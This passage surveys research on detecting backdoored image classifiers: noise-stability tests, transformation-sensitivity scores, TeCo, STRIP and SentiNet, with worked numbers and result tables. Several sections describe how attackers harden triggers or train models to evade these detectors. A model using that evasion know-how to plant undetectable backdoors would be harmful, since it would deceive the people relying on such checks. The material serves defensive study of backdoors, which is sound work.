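The original expectation fails because a triggered image can look close to its clean version but be far from it compared with the noise. Turning nine black pixels white moves an image a distance of 3, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a 784-pixel image nearly as far, about 2.8, but spreads that movement over all 784 directions. Along the direction that would erase the square, it typically moves the image by only 0.1, a thirtieth of the distance needed.

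Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, use an inequality that makes this exact. Let q be the share of noisy copies of a clean image that get the target label, and r the share for the same image with a trigger of length ‖δ‖. Then for any classifier

r ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the target label appears on 1% of the clean image's noisy copies. If the trigger's length equals σ, at most 9% of the triggered image's copies can get the target label. At twice σ the limit is 37%, and at four times σ it is 95%. At thirty times σ the limit is practically 100%, so the nearby class places no real restriction on a nine-pixel square. Training still has to make the trigger's contribution large enough to win, as the margin argument describes.

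The inequality also implies that if a trigger is robust and short compared with the noise, noisy copies of the clean image must often get the target label too. With σ = 1.14, a trigger of length 0.75 and r = 0.9, at least 73% of those copies must get it. A tester can therefore find the backdoor by adding noise to clean images, without ever seeing the trigger.

Xiang and colleagues used this to build a detector for backdoored models. They take one clean image per class, have the network label 1,024 noisy copies of each, and average the share of copies assigned to each class across the images. In a clean network these averages should be fairly even, whereas in a backdoored one the target class should dominate. To decide how uneven is suspicious, they compare the result with those from clean networks of the same design, which they train on a small set of clean images.

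For random triggers no longer than 0.75 on CIFAR-10, the best setting detected 98% of backdoored models and flagged 6% of clean ones. For the BadNets square, a setting that raised no false alarms detected only half the backdoored models. The square is a larger change to the image, so adding noise to a clean image rarely comes close to reproducing it. A backdoored model's output can therefore be very flat around triggered images even when the backdoor is hard to detect around clean ones.

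Xiang and colleagues call r the trigger's robustness. It is calculated from the same label counts as W but also reflects which label dominates. If the trigger fails and the network assigns every noisy copy its original class, W and r are both zero. W alone doesn't distinguish that image from one where the attack succeeds.

### Later measurements on individual images

Work since 2021 has looked at single images and at more fully trained networks. Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets and Blend triggers, trained ResNet-18 models with at least 99% attack success, and disturbed each training image in one randomly placed patch. If m marks the patch, the network sees

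x̂ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

where δ points in the direction that increases the loss. They measured how far the network's probabilities moved using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Most poisoned samples barely moved, while clean ones generally moved more. The two groups overlapped enough that Pu and colleagues didn't try to pick out the poisoned samples directly. Their method uses the least stable images as a small set of probably clean ones and works from there.

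This disturbance differs from Gaussian noise because, as the formula is written, δ replaces the patch instead of being added to it. Since δ's overall length is at most 1, its values are mostly close to zero, so the test resembles blanking out a random part of the image. A random patch will often miss a three-by-three trigger and cover part of the object in the photograph. The result is good evidence that the prediction stays the same when parts of the content are removed, but weaker evidence about how it responds to small changes in every pixel at once. The accompanying theorem reuses SCALE-UP's kernel model and, like SCALE-UP's analysis, requires almost as many poisoned samples as clean ones.

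Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, measured how noise changes the outputs of neurons inside a network. They backdoored a VGG-11 network with a five-by-five white square and compared 1,000 clean test images with triggered versions of the same images. Under weak noise, the outputs changed less on triggered images, although the values were only on the order of thousandths. Under noise strong enough to destroy the image, they changed more on triggered images. Grosse and colleagues' result therefore seems to hold inside the network too, but only for noise that leaves the trigger mostly intact.

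The broadest test so far is by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*. They score an image by how much its probabilities change under Gaussian noise:

score(x) = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

Here p is the network's ordinary probability output, εⱼ is the j-th draw of noise, and J is just 3. If noise lowers the top probability from 0.99 to 0.80 and no other class changes by more, that copy contributes 0.19. Unlike W, the score reflects a shrinking margin even when the predicted label stays the same. Lin and colleagues flag an image as poisoned if its score falls within roughly the lowest 5% of scores from 100 trusted clean images.

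They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained for 100 epochs. With equal class sizes, the detector caught between 89.0% and 98.8% of poisoned samples. On BadNets, it caught 98.5% with a false alarm rate of 5.9%. These results largely address the concerns that Grosse and colleagues used early-stopped networks and relied on batches.

The false alarm rate was higher for some other attacks, reaching 19.6% for a clean-label attack called Narcissus. In theory, the rate should be at most about 6% if the trusted images and the clean images under inspection are interchangeable. They may not be, because the network was trained on the inspected images but not on the trusted ones. Networks tend to make more confident predictions on images they were trained on, which would make clean training images look more suspicious.

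Lin and colleagues also tracked a BadNets backdoor during training. After 20, 50 and 100 epochs, attack success was 82.9%, 93.7% and 98.8%, and the detector identified 88.1%, 96.0% and 98.5% of poisoned samples. The false alarm rate fell from 9.8% to 4.5%. Because the trigger stayed the same, these results support a link between attack success and stability more strongly than a comparison of networks with different triggers would. But the network was also getting better at classifying ordinary images, so the results don't isolate the effect of attack success.

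Flatness is relative. The table gives BadNets attack success after Lin and colleagues added noise to triggered images, with 0.3% of the training data poisoned.

| CIFAR-10 training set | No noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal class sizes | 100% | 84.6% | 77.4% | 68.3% |
| Target class 200 times larger than each other class | 100% | 99.1% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

With a balanced training set, noise at σ = 1.0 breaks the attack on more than a fifth of triggered images. The detector still worked well at this noise level because the model's output changes even more on clean images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the threshold for a balanced training set was around 0.5, meaning that roughly 95% of clean images scored above that.

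When the target class is 200 times larger, the trigger looks much more robust, but the detector does worse, catching 83.3% of BadNets samples with a false alarm rate of 14.3%. About 96% of the clean training images belong to the target class. If noise tends to shift predictions towards the largest class, the predictions for those images stay the same, and they look as stable as poisoned ones. The SVHN threshold accordingly dropped from around 0.5 to about 0.001. A high value of r is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often clean images get the target label after noise is added.

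Lin and colleagues also claim that their method is guaranteed to detect any sufficiently large trigger, based on the same inequality as Xiang and colleagues' result. They prove only the converse, that a triggered image with a low score must have a trigger of at least a certain size. An image with a large trigger could still get a high score if the network had learned the trigger poorly.

The results of the two noise studies conflict most clearly on WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 WaNet models on traffic signs and 20 on house numbers, and took the majority label over 1,024 noisy copies of each test image. Even at small σ, attack success dropped quickly while clean accuracy hardly changed, so predictions were less stable on triggered images than on clean ones. Lin and colleagues, who treat stable predictions as a sign of poisoning, detected 93.7%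 of WaNet's poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 with a false alarm rate of 6.5%. However, they used stronger noise and inspected training images. A network's prediction may be stable under noise for a warped image it has memorised, but change easily for a new image with the same warp.

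## Changes that make triggered images less stable than clean ones

Random noise rarely changes the predicted label of an image with a working trigger, but small rotations and shifts disturb triggered images more than clean ones. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022) built a detector on this effect in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*. It flags a training image when the network's response to it is unusually unstable, while noise-based detectors flag images with unusually stable responses.

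### Poisoned samples that return to their original class

Chen, Wu and Wang studied features, the inputs to a network's last layer. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the features of poisoned samples clustered together regardless of what objects the images showed. After a slight rotation of the images, the cluster broke up, and the poisoned samples' features moved close to those of clean images from their true classes. The features of clean images moved much less. These observations come from t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional features in two dimensions and can distort distances.

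To put a number on the movement, they use the squared distance between an image's features before and after the change:

Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, and τ is the transformation. The score is called feature consistency towards transformations, although a high value means low consistency. Suppose there are two features, and rotating a clean car moves it from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which gives a score of 2. A car with the trigger starts in the poisoned cluster at (6, 0). If the rotation disables the trigger, the car moves out of that cluster to join the other rotated cars at (1, 1), which gives a much higher score of 26.

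The prediction returns to the original class after rotation because the car is still in the image, and a network that no longer detects the trigger classifies the car as usual. This doesn't show that the network's features for the unrotated image still contained information about the car, because the network processes the rotated image from scratch.

Chen, Wu and Wang tested eight attacks on ResNet-18 networks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The attacks included patches, Blend patterns, clean-label attacks and ISSBA, all with 10% poisoning. The transformation combined a rotation with an affine change, which can shift, stretch or shear an image. They trained each network for a few epochs and scored every training image. They labelled the top 5% of scores poisoned and the bottom 20% clean, and left the rest undecided.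 In most cases, nearly 100% of the labels in each group were correct.

This precision is less impressive than it sounds. With 10% poisoning, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 poisoned samples, but the top 5% contains only 2,500 images, so half the poisoned samples could behave like clean ones without affecting the result. In the other group, choosing images at random would already give 90% precision, because 90% of the images are clean. The fixed 5% cutoff is also better suited to heavy poisoning. With 1% poisoning, only 500 samples would be poisoned, so at least 2,000 of the 2,500 flagged images would be clean.

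Chen, Wu and Wang provide better evidence by training the backdoored network to unlearn the samples labelled poisoned and relearn those labelled clean. On CIFAR-10, this cut average attack success over seven attacks from 97.3% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92.4%. They then repeated the procedure on four attacks with other ways of choosing the samples. With the loss-based score from Anti-Backdoor Learning, the Blend attack still succeeded 24.7% of the time, whereas the feature score brought all four attacks below 0.5%.

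Two of those four were clean-label attacks, where a poisoned sample's original class is also the target class. If rotation disables the trigger on such a sample, the predicted label should stay the same, so a detector that uses only labels would miss the change. The sample's features can still move from the poisoned cluster toward those of ordinary images in the target class, which may be why the score worked on these attacks too.

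### Moving or fading the trigger

Rotating an image also moves its trigger. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested how much the trigger's position matters. They backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with a three-by-three black and grey square in the bottom-right corner. Moving the square two or three pixels at test time, with the rest of the image unchanged, cut attack success from 100% to below 50%.

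The trigger's appearance also mattered. Darkening its grey pixels from their original value of 128 made attack success fall sharply, but brightening them, even to 255, had no effect. The network seems to have learned to respond to pixels in that corner that are roughly as bright as the original trigger or brighter.

The training procedure may have exaggerated the effect of position. Li and colleagues randomly shifted and cropped the training images before stamping the square on them, so the square stayed in the same place while the objects moved. An attacker who only supplies poisoned images can't control this order. If the victim shifts the images during training, the trigger moves with them, and the network may learn to recognize it in nearby positions.

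A tester can move a trigger without finding it first by transforming the whole image. Li and colleagues tried a left-right flip and ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and adds black borders of random width to restore its original size. They also trained hardened versions of the attacks by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned samples. The table shows attack success on ResNet-34.

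| Attack | Unchanged image | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| BadNets, hardened | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |
| Clean-label, hardened | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

Flipping disabled the BadNets square but only reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.1% to 93.6%. It did not affect the clean-label attack because that attack's symmetrical trigger looks the same when flipped. Position can also matter for a trigger that covers the whole image. When Li and colleagues used a faint, specially computed noise pattern of this kind, a flip cut attack success from 100% to 0.7%.

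They also made saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction. On triggered images, these pixels were mostly in the trigger. After the image was shrunk and padded, the pixels followed the object's outline, which fits the return to the original class that Chen, Wu and Wang saw. With the hardened attack, these pixels stayed on the trigger.

Even with hardening, attack success dropped sharply when the tester shrank images by more than the attacker had during training. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), the same group also tested hardening by printing triggered images and photographing them from different distances. The hardened trigger worked in all of the few photographs they show, while the ordinary BadNets trigger failed in every one.

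Changes that left the trigger in place weakened the attacks much less. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.08, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Accuracy on clean images fell to 36.4%, but BadNets still succeeded on 100% of triggered images. When they changed hue, contrast, brightness and saturation, every attack still had a success rate above 92%. The same group used the same kinds of trigger in the flipping tests, so the type of change must account for much of the difference.

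### Attack success as the change gets stronger

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) returned to this question with more attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, they widened the borders in ShrinkPad and hid a larger share of the image in BDMAE, which uses a separate network to fill in the hidden parts. Strengthening either transformation lowered both attack success and accuracy on clean images. The features of clean images also changed, so a large feature change isn't specific to triggers once the transformation is strong enough.

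They then applied both methods to seven attacks. Four of them show how much the outcome depends on the trigger.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No change | ShrinkPad | BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Blend | 100% | 5.9% | 84.8% |
| WaNet | 100% | 34.8% | 99.9% |
| BATT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BDMAE nearly eliminated the BadNets attack but barely weakened WaNet. A likely reason is that the network can't infer a small square in a hidden corner from the surrounding pixels, so it fills the corner with ordinary background. A warp or a faint picture covers the whole image, so enough of it remains in the visible parts for the attack to work.

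BATT uses a transformation as its trigger, such as rotating the whole image. ShrinkPad moves every pixel but doesn't remove this trigger, because a rotated image is still rotated after shrinking. A spatial change therefore disables a trigger only if it alters something the trigger depends on.

The *REFINE* results also cast doubt on how well hardening works. The seven attacks included a version of Li and colleagues' hardened attack, which had kept 100% success under ShrinkPad in the original tests. Chen, Shao and colleagues measured success rates of only 13.7% on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on 50 classes of ImageNet. They may have shrunk the images by more than the attack allowed for, a weakness Li and colleagues had already found. Either way, hardening a trigger against some shifts doesn't make it robust to shifts in general.

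### Using uneven stability as the signal

If triggers still work after some changes to an image but not others, a detector can look for that inconsistency. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) does this with a method called TeCo. TeCo applies 15 standard corruptions to an image, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the lowest level at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The image's score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score marks the image as suspicious.

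Suppose a triggered image keeps its label under nine corruptions at every level but loses it at level 1 under the other six. This gives nine 6s and six 1s, with a standard deviation of 2.45. A clean image that changes label at level 3 under eight corruptions and level 4 under seven scores only 0.50. TeCo measures the spread of these numbers rather than the image's overall stability, so if a trigger survived all 15 corruptions at every level, every number would be 6 and the score would be zero, the least suspicious value possible.

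TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and four network designs, all with 10% poisoning. Its lowest score was 0.682, against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. TeCo needs only predicted labels and no clean images, but someone still has to choose a threshold. With the threshold fixed at 1, it correctly classified about 79% of images as triggered or clean.

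Liu and colleagues also tested which corruptions matter by sorting the 15 into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital changes (JPEG compression, pixelation, contrast changes and elastic distortion). Noise alone gave an average AUROC of 0.780, blur alone 0.661 and digital changes alone 0.536, barely better than guessing. Noise combined with any one other group reached at least 0.900. All four groups together gave 0.945, which fell to 0.771 without noise but stayed above 0.92 when any other single group was left out. Much of TeCo's signal therefore seems to come from comparing the effects of noise with those of other corruptions, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that triggers still work after noise but not after shifts.

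Liu and colleagues suggest that triggers have to be simple and repetitive for a network to learn them easily. Some corruptions damage texture and others damage structure, so a simple pattern may survive one kind but not the other. Clean images contain plenty of both texture and structure, so they should degrade more evenly. The researchers consider this explanation likely but leave a formal theory to later work.

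When Liu and colleagues applied thresholds from backdoored networks to an unpoisoned traffic-sign network, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images. Clean images therefore don't always degrade evenly, and how evenly they degrade depends on the network. Liu and colleagues propose using a high false alarm rate as a hint that the network has no backdoor, but a tester with a single suspicious image can't calculate that rate.

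TeCo also did worse when the label depended on both the trigger and the content. In an all-to-all attack, where the trigger moves each class to a different one, its average AUROC on traffic signs was 0.775, compared with 0.940 for the ordinary attacks on the same network design. Here, corruptions that damage the content can change the label even if the trigger survives.

An attacker who knows about TeCo can try to train the model so that corruptions affect triggered and clean images alike. Liu and colleagues did this by adding a penalty whenever corruptions affected a triggered image differently from its clean version. With BadNets, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.576, but clean accuracy also dropped from 92% to 51%. With ISSBA, a small penalty lowered the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591 while attack success stayed at 92% and clean accuracy at 90%. The same approach didn't work on two other datasets,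 where the AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

TeCo did less well in the newest test. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, ran it against three attacks on vision transformers and measured AUROCs of 0.63, 0.51 and 0.89, with false alarm rates between 40% and 62%. The type of network can't fully explain this, because TeCo averaged 0.985 on a large vision transformer in the 2023 tests. All three newer attacks use patches that the attacker has optimised for the particular network. Such a patch may withstand a wider range of corruptions than a plain square, or fail under all of them at similar levels, and either would lower TeCo's score.

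### What decides the direction

The findings are compatible because a backdoored network can ignore most of an image and still depend heavily on one narrow feature. Triggered images can be more or less stable than clean ones under a given change, depending on how much the change damages that feature compared with the rest of the image.

The margin argument makes this more exact. Take a network with only two classes, an image with a content margin of m and a trigger that adds T. Suppose a change leaves a fraction c of the content's effect and a fraction r of the trigger's. The clean image then has a margin of cm, and the triggered image has a margin of rT − cm towards the target class. The triggered image keeps its label as long as

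r / c > m / T

With m = 5 and T = 12, the limit on r/c is about 0.42, so a change restores the original label only if the fraction of the trigger's effect that remains is less than 0.42 times the fraction of the content's effect that remains. A change that weakens both equally doesn't change the label, because r/c is then 1. Noise that leaves 40% of the content's effect and 90% of the trigger's reduces the clean image's margin to 2, while the triggered image has a margin of 8.8 towards the trigger's target class. A flip that leaves 95% of the content's effect and none of the trigger's gives both images a margin of 4.75 towards the original class.

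Real networks don't scale their responses this neatly, and a change can also create evidence for a third class. But the condition fits the measurements. Li and colleagues' noise greatly weakened the content's effect but not the trigger's, and their flip did the reverse. The condition also explains why some triggers are hard to disable without losing accuracy. If a change damages a whole-image trigger and the content at similar rates, strengthening the change lowers both r and c and leaves their ratio about the same.

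The table compares what this account predicts for five common changes with what the experiments found.

| Change | Expected effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Weak noise spares a bold patch, so triggered images are more stable | BadNets success stayed at 100% while clean accuracy fell to 36.4% (Li and colleagues) |
| Blending in another image | A strong patch survives at reduced strength, but a warp may not | On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.79 for BadNets and 0.40 for WaNet (Liu and colleagues) |
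| Rotation | Moves a corner patch, so triggered images are less stable, unless the trigger is itself a rotation | Features of poisoned samples moved much further than those of clean images (Chen, Wu and Wang) |
| Blur | Erases fine patterns but spares large ones, so the direction varies | TeCo's AUROC was 0.66 with blur alone (Liu and colleagues) |
| Compression | Removes faint detail but spares a bold patch, so the direction varies | TeCo's AUROC was 0.54 with a group of digital changes that includes JPEG (Liu and colleagues) |

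The entries for blur and compression are weaker evidence than the others because TeCo measures how unevenly the prediction for an image changes within a group of corruptions, which doesn't show whether triggered or clean images were more stable. WaNet's AUROC of 0.40 under blending does show that predictions were less stable on triggered images than on clean ones.

Making a change stronger can also reverse its effect, as happened when Pu and colleagues used noise strong enough to destroy the trigger. They compare the fragility of triggered images under strong noise to that of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network without planting a backdoor, but the resemblance is only partial. An adversarial example is usually fragile because it has a small margin, so many kinds of change can restore the right label. A triggered image can have a very large margin and lose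 it only when the change disrupts the trigger.

Object detectors, which locate and name every object in a picture, show a similar reversal. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a trigger that makes a detector report a person who isn't there. When they faintly blended 50 backgrounds into the image, the detector's confidence in the false person barely changed, while its confidence in real objects fluctuated. When they added foreground objects instead, results were less consistent on triggered images than on clean ones. Their method, TRACE, treats both signs as suspicious. The parallel isn't exact, because they link the second effect mainly to triggers that hide objects by suppressing the detector's response to the area around them.

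A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether triggered images will be more or less stable than clean ones, and an attacker can influence this through training. Li and colleagues' hardened square trigger still worked after the flips and shrinking that disabled the ordinary one. If an attacker hardened a trigger against rotation and shearing in the same way, poisoned samples would probably stay in their cluster under Chen, Wu and Wang's transformation. The samples would then get low scores, and the method could place them among the 20% of training images it treats as clean.

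## Detecting triggers by blending in other images

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for a model that is already in use. The owner sees one incoming image at a time, doesn't know what a trigger would look like, and has a small collection of clean images. STRIP blends those clean images into the incoming one. It assumes that blending damages the image's content more than it damages a trigger, so the network's predictions should stay confident for a triggered image and become uncertain for a clean one.

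### How STRIP scores an image

STRIP handles each incoming image x in five steps:

1. Make N copies of x. Gao and colleagues mostly used 100.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random from the owner's collection.
3. Run the network on every blend and record its probabilities, p₁ to p_N.
4. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities and average the results.
5. Flag x as triggered if the average is at or below a cut-off.

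In symbols, with H as the entropy in bits:

score(x) = (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ)

The method needs no labels for x or for the clean images. It uses only the network's outputs, so it also works on a model whose weights the owner can't inspect.

The owner has no triggered images, so the cut-off has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues score a batch of clean images, fit a bell curve to the scores and choose a false alarm rate. The cut-off is the score below which that share of the curve lies. In one CIFAR-10 test, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. One percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which gives

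0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

Gao and colleagues report 0.28, and the difference probably comes from rounding. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.5% moves the cut-off to 0.20.

STRIP sets its cut-off by fitting a bell curve to the entropy scores of clean images, which can put the cut-off below zero, the lowest possible entropy. On MNIST, the clean scores had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so a false alarm rate of 0.05% would give a negative cut-off and STRIP could never flag anything. An owner can avoid this problem by ranking the clean scores instead, as Lin and colleagues do in their noise-based detector. With 99 trusted clean images of the same kind as the incoming ones, flagging only images that score below all 99 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 1% or less, whatever the shape of the distribution.

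### The original results

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of five combinations of dataset and trigger. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs. The table gives the results at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Dataset | Trigger | Mean clean score (bits) | Cut-off | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
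| MNIST | Heart as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.024 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

In these five tests, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. With the small pattern on CIFAR-10, every triggered image scored below a hundred-millionth of a bit, while every clean image scored at least 0.029 bits. Any cut-off between those two values would have separated these images without error.

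The MNIST square was harder to detect, and STRIP passed 37 of the 2,000 triggered digits (1.85%) as clean. The paper's abstract nevertheless gives an overall miss rate below 1%, and the paper's comparison with other detectors gives 0.46%, which is the average of 1.85% for the square and zero for each of the other three triggers. This average is not very reassuring, because an attacker can choose the trigger that STRIP misses most often. Lowering the miss rate for the square to 0.75% required a false alarm rate of 3%.

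On MNIST, a few uncertain predictions can make STRIP miss a trigger, because the network's predictions have low entropy even for blended clean digits, which pushes the cut-off close to zero. If the network's prediction is evenly split between two labels for three of a triggered digit's 100 blends, each of those three has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is at least 0.03 and the digit passes as clean. On CIFAR-10, where the cut-off is 0.28, STRIP would still flag an image with 28 such blends if the predictions for the other 72 had zero entropy.

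Some of STRIP's misses are harmless because the trigger doesn't work on those images. Gao and colleagues looked at triggered CIFAR-10 images that STRIP had passed as clean and found that the network didn't assign most of them to the target class, horse, even without blending. In the test of a shallow network shown alongside these images, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time and STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images at a 1% false alarm rate, so failed attacks could account for all the misses. For the MNIST square, failed attacks can't explain most of the misses, because the attack failed on only 0.14% of triggered digits, or about three in 2,000, while STRIP missed 37.

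Gao and colleagues also tested fainter and larger triggers on CIFAR-10. They made the small pattern between 50% and 90% transparent and trained a new network for each setting. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed 0.1% of triggered images at 90% transparency and none at the other settings. They then used a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, covering the whole image at 70% transparency. STRIP again separated triggered images from clean ones completely, but the margin was small, with a highest triggered score of 0.0024 and a lowest clean score of 0.0035. A faint trigger can presumably survive blending because a network trained on faint examples learns to respond strongly to a weak pattern.

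STRIP often needs fewer than one hundred blends. On GTSRB, about ten were enough to keep every triggered score below every clean one. With ten blends, checking an image took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. The owner can't see when the triggered and clean scores separate, so Gao and colleagues suggest adding blends until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops falling much. It levels off because extra blends average out the random variation from which clean images STRIP draws, but don't remove real differences between incoming images. For example, if those differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 and entropy varies by 0.8 between blends of the same image, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.39 with ten blends and 0.31 with a hundred.

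### Confidence is not agreement

Gao and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the predicted class hardly varies from blend to blend, but average entropy reflects only the network's confidence in each blend. Suppose a two-class network gives one blend the probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.01, 0.99). The predicted classes differ, but each output has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the score is also 0.08. Averaging the two outputs before computing entropy gives (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit.

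An exact identity links the two quantities. If p̄ is the average of the N outputs, then

H(p̄) = (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ) + (1/N) Σₙ KL(pₙ ‖ p̄)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ) is the KL divergence. To see why the identity holds, write out one of the divergences:

KL(pₙ ‖ p̄) = −H(pₙ) − Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ p̄ᵢ

Averaging over the blends turns pₙᵢ in the last sum into p̄ᵢ, so the sum with its minus sign becomes H(p̄). The first term on the right of the identity is STRIP's score. The second term, which STRIP leaves out, measures how much the predictions differ across blends.

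| Outputs on two blends | STRIP's score | Disagreement | Entropy of the averaged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| (0.60, 0.40) and (0.60, 0.40) | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| (0.60, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.60) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.28, STRIP would flag the image in the second row, whose label changes, and pass the one in the third row, whose label doesn't.

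The two quantities often rise together. When blending easily changes an image's label, many of the blends lie near a border between classes, where the network is unsure. The link is weaker for a very confident network. Gao and colleagues counted the labels of 1,000 blends for a few MNIST digits and found that the clean digits received several different labels. Yet the average entropy for clean digits was only 0.196 bits. The missing disagreement term may therefore be large on MNIST, where STRIP missed 1.85% of the images with the square at the 1% setting. The entropy of the averaged output might have separated clean digits from those with the square better.

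Anything that changes a network's confidence also changes STRIP's entropy score, even if every predicted label stays the same. For example, halving all the logits never changes which one is highest, but it raises the entropy for logits of 4, 2 and 1 from 0.76 to 1.31 bits. A cut-off taken from the same network's clean images adjusts for such a general shift, but it can't help if the shift also brings the clean and triggered scores closer together.

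In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell land birds from water birds, using a method that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. The method needs strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. No cut-off allowed STRIP to catch triggered images without also flagging clean ones. The researchers suspect that regularisation left the network unsure about images of every kind, so all of STRIP's scores were high. Another possible cause is a weak backdoor. In their main setting for this method and dataset, the attack succeeded on only about 20% of triggered images, and STRIP would have had no unusual behaviour to detect on the rest.

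### Pasting the suspicious region onto other images

*SentiNet* (2018), by Chou and colleagues, describes a detector that adds part of the suspicious image to clean images, rather than blending other images into the suspicious one as STRIP does. It cuts out the region that most influenced the prediction and pastes it onto the clean images. If most of them then get the suspicious image's label, the region probably contains a trigger.

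SentiNet uses a saliency map to find the region of a suspicious image that most influenced the prediction. It pastes that region onto clean images with known labels and counts how many the network now misclassifies as the suspicious image's class. A large patch could also change predictions just by covering the object underneath, so SentiNet pastes a meaningless pattern over the same area and checks whether the network stays confident. A region is most suspicious when it changes many predictions and the meaningless pattern barely lowers the network's confidence.

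This test avoids one weakness of blending because it pastes the trigger onto each clean image at full strength. In the margin argument, a trigger that adds 12 to the target class's logit still adds about 12 after pasting, instead of 6 in an equal blend. The pasted region also covers some of the clean image's content, which makes it easier for the trigger to change the prediction.

SentiNet works only if the trigger is compact enough to cut out. Chou and colleagues limit their claims to attacks that occupy one continuous part of an image and work on many different images. A whole-image pattern such as the Hello Kitty trigger doesn't meet the first condition. Cutting it out would take most of the picture's original content along with the trigger. Gao and colleagues list a miss rate of 5.74% and a false alarm rate of 6.04% for SentiNet, compared with 0.46% and 1% for STRIP. But the figures come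 from different datasets, so they don't show which detector is better.

### When blending removes the trigger

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, tested STRIP on a much larger scale. They trained 409 backdoored networks on four datasets and kept only those whose attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more. The triggers included patches of several sizes, scattered pixels, noise, photo filters and smooth patterns. Patches appeared in the middle of the image as well as near its edges. The table shows STRIP's results on the 376 networks with a fixed trigger, using a cut-off set for 1% false alarms.

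| Dataset | Networks | Miss rate | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 108 | 50.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84 | 28.1% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52 | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| GTSRB | 132 | 73.8% | 0.0% |

The detection rates behind these averages varied widely between networks, with standard deviations from 24 to 37 percentage points, so STRIP worked well on some networks and failed badly on others. The actual false alarm rates also differed from the intended 1%. The rate of 0.0% on GTSRB may mean that many cut-offs calculated from the bell curve were at or below zero, in which case STRIP would have flagged nothing. Kiourti and colleagues plotted results for the whole range of cut-offs on MNIST and GTSRB and concluded that none separated the groups well, so choosing a better cut-off wouldn't have solved the problem.

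Kiourti and colleagues looked at individual blends and found that many no longer contained a working trigger. In one, part of a traffic-sign trigger landed on a white area of the clean image, and the network gave the blend the clean image's label instead of the target label. They describe the blending as adding the two images together. If pixel values stop at 1, full brightness, then adding white to trigger pixels of 0.3 and 0.9 turns both into 1, and the pattern disappears. Averaging the images would keep half of the contrast between those pixels. Another blend looked so unlike the training data that the network gave it a label matching neither original image nor the target class.

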